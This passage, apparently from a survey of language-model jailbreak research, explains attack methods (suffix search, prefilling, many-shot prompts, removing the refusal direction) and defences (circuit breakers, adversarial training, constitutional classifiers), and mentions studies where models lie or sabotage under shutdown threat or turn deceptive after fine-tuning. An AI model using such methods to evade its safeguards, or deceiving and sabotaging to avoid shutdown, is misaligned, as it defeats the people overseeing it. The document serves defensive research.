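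capability of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

Here Bᵢ₁ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark 1, and so on. For 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Agreement of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. They counted anything below 40% as low.

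| Safety test, where a higher score means safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs that confuse image classifiers | 97.9% |
| ANLI, reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench, the quality of a chatbot's answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| AdvGLUE, language tasks with altered wording | 65.5% |
| Resistance to GCG suffixes | −28.4% |
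| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| Image classifiers under projected gradient descent | −41.8% |

The objection holds for the older text tests but not for jailbreaks. More capable models did much better on ANLI, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks and may have been slightly worse. In the image tests, scores tracked capability closely for naturally confusing photographs but not at all for gradient attacks. Scores on MT-Bench, which Ren and colleagues classed as an alignment test, tracked capability far more closely than scores on the jailbreak tests did.

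The negative correlations for jailbreaks are weak evidence that capable models are easier to jailbreak. Two unrelated rankings of 26 models will typically have a correlation about 20 points above or below zero, so −28% could be chance. The jailbreaks were also a fixed set made for other models, and an attacker who adapted to each model might have got a different ranking. The group warned that a low correlation does not show whether a test is any good. The results do suggest that scale alone was not solving the problem among the models of 2024, but correlations cannot settle whether jailbreak resistance is a form of alignment.

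### Helpers that can be fooled

FAR AI's essay appeared in March 2023, before the automated attacks on chatbots, and gave alignment researchers a reason other than criminal misuse to care about robustness. Many plans for aligning an advanced AI, which the essay calls the main system, rely on a second AI, the helper, to train or check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the helper is the reward model, and training can find answers that fool it even without an attacker. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described this kind of danger in 2016.

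There was already evidence of this on a small scale. The essay notes that reward models for language sometimes give high scores to gibberish.

FAR AI rated the risk for several alignment methods by how capable the main system would be of exploiting the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. The risk was high for learning from a reward model and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise a more capable AI. It was lower where the main system only imitates human examples, because fooling the helper brings no reward, and where the helper only inspects the finished system. Inspection still leaves some pressure, because a company that has spent heavily on training is unlikely to discard a model after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, which gives the model several chances to pass the check for the wrong reasons.

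The essay's main evidence that a highly capable helper could still be fooled came from Go. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, lost 97% of its games to an adversary trained with less than 14% as much computing power. The adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, although about 2,000 are enough for it to play well above human level. The researchers had picked Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since their whole purpose is to resist an opponent.

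The essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These numbers are personal judgements.

The argument is less alarming if people keep rating the main system's latest answers. When the system finds an answer that fools the reward model, people can mark it down and retrain the reward model before much harm is done, so the reward model only has to be reliable for the answers the system currently gives. FAR AI accepted that this would help, but feared that the system might find new tricks faster than people could correct them, or learn to fool the people too. One robot had already learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it was not. FAR AI therefore favoured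 alignment methods that still work when some helpers fail, rather than attempts to make every helper robust.

FAR AI was much less worried about the failures that jailbreaks exploit. It believed that a main system with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous if outsiders could sometimes trick it, although it would be an attractive target for hostile states.

### Agents, and problems worth avoiding

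Kolter also called defence a matter of economics, and doubted that companies would accept a worse product to stop a few people from extracting bad advice. He was more worried about agents, systems in which a language model reads outside material and acts on it. He said that tokens are like program code to a language model, so a company that lets its agent read an untrusted web page is running untrusted code. He urged heavy investment in defences against prompt injection, and said that in the meantime people should use language models only where they have limited the possible damage or can accept it.

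Carlini's field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made little progress on getting models to recognise slightly altered pictures, which any five-year-old can do. He told alignment researchers to avoid any problem that was a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, "[b]ecause if it is, you're going to lose". Ensuring that a model never gives bomb instructions, whatever anyone types, is such a problem. Ensuring that no single answer from the model can cause a disaster need not be, because designers can also do this by restricting what the model has access to. FAR AI's preference for methods that tolerate failure follows the same logic.

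### Replies from 2025 and after

Later critics within adversarial machine learning focused more on the quality of the research than on the word "alignment". In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argued that the move to language models had made things worse for a field that was already progressing slowly. Schwinn and colleagues agreed, and proposed separating the parts of the problem again by testing one type of harm at a time on models that anyone can download.

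In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, which ICLR Blogposts published in 2025, Rando complained that jailbreaking had become a new ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. He wrote that most papers raised the success rate of a known trick by a few points. He wanted new attacks to break a defence that people believed to be sound, or to explore a new kind of system. Some colleagues replied that even minor papers train people who may later do something better, and Rando largely agreed. Others said that commercial systems had become harder to break. He agreed but attributed this mostly to the growing number of hidden components around the models, and he considered worst-case robustness unsolved. In passing, he called the security and the safety of language models "very different".

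Meanwhile, misalignment researchers had begun studying problems other than jailbreaks. *AI Safety at the Frontier* chose as its February 2025 paper of the month a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models became deceptive and hostile to human values in unrelated conversations, although no one had told them to. A jailbreak usually affects only the conversation in which the user tries it, but this change was in the model itself and needed no attacker.

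Other researchers stage a situation in which a model has a goal, access to tools and a threat of being shut down, then watch whether it lies or sabotages its task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such tests and cautions that they show what might happen under those conditions, not how models behave in everyday use. The researcher still plays the adversary, as Carlini had recommended, but looks for harm that no user has asked for.

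## 2024: Shared benchmarks, borrowed defences and explanations of why refusals fail

In earlier work on image classifiers, adaptive attacks repeatedly broke new defences, and researchers slowly agreed on common tests. The same thing happened with chatbots from late 2023 to the end of 2024, and some of the same researchers were involved. In trying to explain why the defences and the original refusal training failed, researchers also learned about alignment training itself.

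Measuring the success of attacks was harder than it had been for images, because a harmful reply has no formal definition. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different ways of testing attacks in earlier papers. Many papers used word matching, which counts a jailbreak as a success if the reply contains no stock refusal phrases. Cutting replies off at a different length could change the success rate by up to 30%.

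### What counts as a successful jailbreak

In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench, a benchmark of 510 forbidden behaviours, and used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the request or clearly tries to. Malicious code counts even if it has bugs, but a vague reply or a general discussion of the subject does not. The group chose this rule to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its skill. For copyright, however, the model has to reproduce the protected text.

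HarmBench's creators also wanted requests that a search engine could not answer. One of them searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several collections. The searcher found answers to half of the requests from AdvBench, the test set of the 2023 suffix attack, but to none of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with specific background material. *HarmBench* also reports that robustness did not depend on model size within a family but varied widely between families. No attack worked on every model, and no model resisted every attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as a standardised benchmark for the field.

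Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made the opposite choice about skill. They had tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4 43% of the time, and most of the replies turned out to be empty or incoherent. Their benchmark therefore measures how much a reply would help the person asking:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

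A language model acts as judge, setting "refused" to 1 or 0 and scoring the other two qualities from 1 to 5. The program then converts those two scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The 313 requests have answers that a person with internet access could find within an hour, so that the judge has something definite to check.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) stayed closest to the image research. They built their public ranking on the code of RobustBench, the ranking for image classifiers, and invited attacks tailored to particular defences. They also stored the attack prompts so that others could repeat the tests. They paired each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to identify models that are safe only because they refuse too much. LLaMA-2-Chat, which had resisted attacks well, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with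 9% for Vicuna, though some of these requests were borderline.

The definitions can give very different results. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and the chatbot refuses 20. Of the other 80 replies, only 20 contain anything usable, and another 30 are genuine but botched attempts to comply. A judge that counts every non-refusal reports a success rate of 80%, which mostly measures how often the chatbot avoided certain phrases. HarmBench's rule also counts the botched attempts, so it gives 50%, and a judge that requires usable content reports 20%. Someone studying whether the model keeps to its developer's rules might reasonably prefer the 50%, while someone worried about misuse would want the 20%.

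### From word matching to model judges

On HarmBench's labelled replies, word matching agreed with human readers 70% of the time, while a language model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained as a judge agreed with them 93% of the time. Word matching also classed about 72% of random harmless paragraphs as successful jailbreaks because they contained no refusal.

Souly and colleagues asked five people to score 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 1. Word matching overstated the scores by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement. The HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges both came within 0.02 of the human average.

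The ranking may have reversed because the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals also made the answers worse. To test this without refusals affecting the results, the group tried 37 kinds of jailbreak on Dolphin, a model retrained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that had most often overcome other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. The same happened when the group gave OpenAI's GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. The models were still vulnerable, because an attacker who picked the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged a score of at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1.

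Model judges make mistakes too. Chao and colleagues compared six judges' verdicts on 300 replies, 100 of them to harmless requests, with the majority view of three experts. The table omits one judge, a newer version of Llama Guard that did slightly worse than GPT-4.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies judged harmful | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
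| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

HarmBench's judge did noticeably worse here than on its makers' own data, largely because it flagged harmless replies. Such errors distort results in a predictable way. If the true success rate is s, the judge misses a share m of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the reported rate is

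s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

If the true rate were 20%, word matching would measure it as 70% and Llama 3 as 28%. If the true rate were zero, Llama 3 would still measure it as about 12%. The error should be smaller for a well-defended model, because plain refusals are easier to recognise than the mixture in this test. Still, a difference of a few percentage points between two defences may be due entirely to the judge's errors.

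Results for GCG, the suffix search of 2023, show how much these choices matter. With a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded against LLaMA-2-Chat 56% of the time in its inventors' tests, 32% on HarmBench and 3% on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. So success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even when the attack and the model have the same names.

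### Random changes to the prompt

One early defence adapted randomized smoothing from image research, where it protects a classifier by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and combining the answers. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied the idea to text after noticing that small random changes disable most GCG suffixes. Inserting random characters equal to a tenth of the suffix's length, or overwriting a stretch that long, reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their program randomly changes some characters in each of several copies of a prompt, sends them all to the chatbot and follows the majority of the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the method, describes it as a wrapper that fits around any language model.

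The vote magnifies whatever difference the random changes make. Suppose the program uses ten copies and the attack needs to succeed on at least six. If the copies are independent, a fragile suffix that survives the changes 10% of the time wins the vote about 0.015% of the time, while an attack that survives 80% of the time wins it about 97% of the time. A forbidden request in ordinary English can survive a few typing errors because the model can still read it.

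JailbreakBench tested SmoothLLM and two other defences, a perplexity filter and erase-and-check. The perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as strings of meaningless symbols. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safeguard classifier on what remains. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request.

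| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| A popular hand-written prompt | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| A prompt improved by random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

The first two defences worked well against the meaningless suffixes that had inspired them and poorly against readable text. These figures overstate the protection, because Chao and colleagues reused attacks made for the undefended model and noted that an adaptive attack might do better. SmoothLLM also has a drawback for ordinary users, since the chatbot has to read damaged prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the trade-off as unfavourable and proposes rewording the prompt without changing its meaning.

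### Adversarial training on prompts and inside the network

Adversarial training had held up better than other defences for image classifiers, so it was an obvious candidate for chatbots. Mazeika and colleagues noted that it serves a different purpose there. For images, it trains a classifier to give the same label to every picture close to the original. A jailbreak need not resemble any original prompt, so the aim for a chatbot is to prevent certain outputs whatever the input.

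The practical obstacle was speed. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. The group wanted to train on eight attacked prompts in each of 500 steps, and building each of these from scratch would have taken over 1,300 hours on one processor. Instead they kept a pool of 180 prompts and improved a few of them slightly at each step, replacing some from time to time. The whole run then took 16 hours on eight processors. The method, which they called R2D2, minimises

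−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x)

along with the usual loss on harmless conversations. Here x is an attacked prompt, t is the agreeable opening that GCG tries to produce, and r is a refusal. The first term makes the opening less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely.

GCG succeeded on only 5.9% of requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8% for LLaMA-2-Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG. In later tests for the circuit breakers paper, GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time and PAIR 59.9%. In the original tests, R2D2 also scored lower than a comparable model for conversation quality, at 6.0 out of 10 against 6.5.

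In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) adapted their attacks to each model they tested. Against R2D2, the attacks succeeded on all 50 harmful requests. The best earlier result was 61%, on a different set of requests. The attacks also reached 100% on LLaMA-2-Chat, GPT-4o and several versions of Claude, with GPT-4 as the judge, although it made a number of false identifications on Claude 2.1. No single method worked on every model. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same for image defences in 2020, and they too had mostly needed only simple attacks.

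A second approach avoids the search for words. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attacked the numbers inside the network. Split the model into a first part f, which turns a prompt x into internal activity, and a second part g, which turns that activity into a reply. The attacker looks for a small change δ that makes a harmful answer ỹ likely, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make a refusal y likely in spite of it:

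attacker: min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), where the size of δ is at most ε

trainer: min over the weights of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

This is close to Mądry's contest for images. The network's activity can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, so projected gradient descent works without guessing at tokens. The researchers hoped that training against disturbances at this level would also protect against prompts nobody had thought of, since many prompts might disturb the network in similar ways.

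On a version of Llama 3, the method cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. On LLaMA-2 it equalled or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with a similar method that disturbs the embeddings, so these results reflect both. They checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it had counted as successful had failed, so the true rates may have been even lower. They could still jailbreak the model with prompts they wrote by hand.

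### Circuit breakers

Three of the suffix attack's developers, Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, also helped to develop the best-known defence of 2024. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal training and adversarial training both leave the model able to produce harmful text once an attacker gets past the refusal. They tried to disrupt the internal states that lead to such text, whatever the attacker had typed.

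They needed two collections of examples, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. Let h be the original model's internal activity on an example and h′ the activity of the model in training. The two losses are

on harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h′))

on the rest: ‖h − h′‖

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the first loss turns the activity on harmful text away from its original direction until the cosine is 0. The second loss keeps the activity on all other text as it was. Training gradually puts less weight on the first loss and more on the second. If the finished model starts to write a harmful answer, its internal activity soon stops resembling that of a model writing such an answer, and it often produces gibberish.

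The table gives the attack success rates on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

| Attack | Refusal training only | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker changes the embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average over ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Scores for general ability fell by less than 1%. The share of harmless requests that the model refused nearly tripled, from 2.2% to 6.2%, but was still low.

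Circuit breakers also worked against adversarial images, reducing compliance with harmful requests by 84% even when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for small photographs. For AI agents, they reduced harmful actions by more than 80%, even when the attacker could force the agent to begin the action. Zou and colleagues explained that this did not solve the older problem of image robustness, because an image could still make the model mistake a cat for a truck. Neither label is harmful, so the mistake would not trigger a circuit breaker. They also limited their claim to single-turn conversations.

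Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and succeeded every time (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024). They compared the original result to the overoptimistic claims once common in computer vision. Ordinary users cannot change embeddings, so the attack does not show that someone typing into a chatbot could bypass the defence. But Zou and colleagues had used the embedding test as a stand-in for the worst case, and it no longer supported their claim.

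### Human testers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) ran a test with people that was relevant to ordinary use. They hired experienced testers to attack defended versions of Llama 3 through a chat window. A tester had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, and another tester could start again if the result was only partial or a reviewer rejected it. An attack counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o judged it successful. The group also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeded.

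| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, training to refuse partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet, a commercial version of circuit breakers | 0%, as its makers reported | 70.4% |

The rules explain part of the difference. Each automated attack had only one message, while people could carry on a conversation, and about 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn. However, two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the people could not see. Li and colleagues concluded that low success rates for automated attacks had not shown the defences to be safe in ordinary conversation. They did not conclude that people are better attackers in general. The defences also ranked differently in the two tests, with Cygnet resisting automated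 attacks better than plain circuit breakers but doing worse against people.

Successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence. A determined criminal could spend much longer to get a single answer. The testers also noticed that the defences made the models worse for everyday use. One described the models as too safe and wrote that "as a user, I wouldn't want to use any of them".

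Li and colleagues also used an existing method to train a version of Llama 3 to forget dangerous biology, then had testers attack it. The testers recovered answers to more of the 43 questions than the automated attacks combined, by 25.6 percentage points. The training had hidden at least some of the knowledge without removing it.

### Refusals a few words deep

These failures raised the question of what refusal training had changed. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study of jailbreak pictures, worked with a new group on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that the training mainly affects the opening of a reply. When they gave LLaMA-2-Chat 330 harmful instructions, it began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

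They then tested the version of LLaMA-2 that had never had refusal training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its replies with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. In a similar experiment with Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model trained only to continue text already seldom gives help after a refusal. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

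To find out whether it does this in practice, Qi and colleagues compared models with and without the training at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the trained model's probability for the next token w, and q(w) is the untrained model's. As an invented example, suppose there are only two possible tokens. At the start of a reply, the trained model gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 96%, and the untrained model gives it 10%. The divergence is then about 2. If the trained model gives one of the tokens 60% at the thirtieth position and the untrained model gives it 58%, the divergence there is about 0.001. In the real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

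The group therefore predicted that a model would rarely recover once it had begun a harmful answer. When they supplied the first few tokens of such an answer, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. The experiment measured the tendency that GCG exploits and that Wei and colleagues had described in 2023.

Two features of the training encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't start by helping and then change their minds, so the model never sees a reply that does. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own replies, and once it always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a bad opening to learn to recover from. Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and training on them made several common attacks less effective. But people broke DeRTa,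 which is based on a similar idea, more often than any other defence in Li's test. Refusing later in an answer helps against attacks on the opening, but not necessarily against a person who misleads the model over a whole conversation.

Later work supports the finding about the opening and finds that training can also affect the text after it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that introduces examples in stages. The staged method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one, on average across three models. Models trained in stages were also more resistant to attacks on the opening.

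A model's internal activity may also show that an answer is harmful even while the model continues it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally mark the start of the chatbot's turn and inserted them partway through its answers. The activity at those tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones far better than the activity at the answer's own words, and the difference grew clearer as the answer went on. The paper's method uses this signal to restore the refusal. The jailbreak suffixes made for Gemma 2 had worked largely by interfering with the same kind of token.

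### One direction, or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. Ball and colleagues later used this direction to explain why some suffixes transfer.

A difference between averages could be a side effect of refusal rather than a cause, so the researchers tested the effects of removing the direction and of adding it. The chat models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. When the researchers removed the activity along this one direction, the models refused far less and produced unsafe answers. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions. The researchers described the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

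Surprisingly, the effect of so much training depended on one direction among the thousands in which a model's activity can vary. The result also fits Kolter's view that training had hidden dangerous knowledge without erasing it. Researchers have since found more such directions, which the experiment had not ruled out.

According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks that the model could not do or that the user had not explained properly. Yet strengthening or weakening any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers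 traced this to a shared core of internal features, while other features mostly affect how the model words its refusal. The single direction reported in 2024 therefore approximates the shared part well, but the full mechanism is more complicated.

*Minionese* also describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found one signal for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks removed the refusal signal, but the model still represented the request as harmful. In those cases, teaching the model to recognise more kinds of harmful request would not have helped, because it already recognised the requests as harmful.

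A defender can use the surviving signal without relying on the model to refuse. Zou and colleagues tried a simple version in 2024, using a small classifier that monitored Llama 3's internal activity at every token and stopped the reply if it detected harm. This reduced the average attack success rate in five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. But none of the attackers knew about the classifier or tried to fool it, so the tests were not adaptive.

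## 2023 to 2026: How company safety teams took up jailbreak research

By 2024 the companies behind the leading chatbots were publishing jailbreak research. Their chatbots' failures were public, since anyone could post a screenshot. The work also suited engineering teams because they could try to lower the attack success rate, even though it is an imperfect measure. Safety policies then made resistance to misuse a condition of release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards before the company releases a model that could seriously help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied this higher standard, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the recruiting post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company's safeguards team builds classifiers that check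 every turn of a conversation with Opus.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published on 2 April 2024, described a weakness in the company's own product. The attack exploits a long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context windows held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023, but a year later some held a million. An attacker can use the extra room for a long series of invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then add their own question. Claude 2 still refused after a handful of these dialogues. The researchers tried up to 256, and beyond a certain number the model became increasingly likely to comply.

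The relation between the number of examples and the attack's success followed a power law, which can be written

L(n) = C · n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples, C and α are constants, and L is a loss that falls as a harmful reply becomes more likely. As an invented illustration, suppose C is 8, α is 0.5, and L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply. Four examples then give a loss of 4, or a probability of about 2%. With 64 examples the loss is 1 and the probability is 37%, and with 256 the loss is 0.5 and the probability is 61%. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, 2024), the conference version of the study, reports that the pattern held for up to hundreds of examples and that the attack worked on the most widely used closed models.

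Anthropic found the same kind of curve when it gave the model examples of harmless tasks. The attack seems to exploit the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which is one of its most useful abilities. This would explain why larger models, which tend to learn better this way, often needed fewer examples before they gave a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that some jailbreaks would become a bigger problem as models grew, for a similar reason.

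It also helps to explain why Anthropic only delayed the jailbreak when it trained the model to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot attacks. Suppose the extra training doubles C to 16 in the invented example. The attacker can cancel the improvement by using four times as many examples, which still fit in the context window. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Shortening the context window would have stopped the attack completely, but it would also have made the model less useful for long documents.

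Anthropic told rival companies and academic researchers about the attack in confidence before publishing it. It argued that others would soon find such a simple method, and that it was better to work on the problem before models could do catastrophic harm.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic's next major defence used separate classifiers instead of relying on the chatbot to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier in front of the chatbot to read what the user sends and a second behind it to read the reply. The "constitution" of the title is a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary English. For chemical weapons, permitted subjects include explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals.

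A language model without refusal training writes questions on every subject in both lists and answers them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The program then makes more examples by translating and rewording these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless conversations supplied by contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new training data without first collecting real examples of the misuse.

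The second classifier has to work while the chatbot is still writing, because users expect to see the reply appear word by word. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. Its training loss, slightly simplified, is

Σₜ −log p(correct label | first t tokens) + λ · (ordinary next-token loss)

The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier close to the language model it started as. Later in training, the researchers gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far in the reply. This matches how the system works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the reply.

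Sharma and colleagues aimed to defend only against universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that reliably extract detailed answers to the great majority of questions in one dangerous field. They reasoned that an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs correct help at many steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. If he needs ten detailed answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, he gets all ten about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues used a similar calculation, also with a 60% chance, and stressed that it was only illustrative. A patient attacker could improve his odds by asking again.

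### The first bounty

To test an early version, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours trying. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

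Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One attack seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered a stop. The automatic grader gave many of the highest scores to answers of little use, for reasons such as their great length. Souly and colleagues had seen the opposite fault in older graders, which counted empty replies as successes.

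The tested version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that refuses so many requests is much easier to make robust than a practical one. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with a longer list of permitted subjects and a smaller, cheaper model as the classifier. They tested it with automated attacks about chemical weapons, including kinds of attack they had left out of the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a chatbot with refusal training alone and under 5% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable rise for chemistry questions, and running the chatbot took 23.7% more computing power.

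An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 extra refusals in every million conversations. Since few people ask a chatbot about chemical weapons, nearly all of those refusals would block harmless requests. The bounty participants also never attacked the version with the low refusal rate, and the attackers in the automated test did not adapt to it.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty prompts against several arrangements of the strict version.

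| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference to how often these prompts worked. This was a harsh test, because participants had written the prompts to get past a model with both refusal training and classifiers. The success rate was low even without safeguards, because participants had often disguised a question so heavily that a model that didn't refuse still failed to give the forbidden answer.

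### The successor of 2026

A year later Anthropic reported that people had beaten the earlier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further bounties with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A version of the older system, set to refuse few ordinary requests, had 13 such vulnerabilities. Four were universal, meaning they answered all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours' work. The first bounty had probably produced no universal jailbreaks partly because the system it tested refused too many ordinary requests to be sold as a product.

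Some attacks succeeded because the output classifier read replies without the question, and certain replies look harmless on their own. These attacks also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them with Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results worried them because it suggested that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

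The first improvement was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the old pair. The group then put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. The first-stage classifier can flag conversations on weak evidence, because a flag only sends the conversation to the second classifier and does not trigger a refusal.

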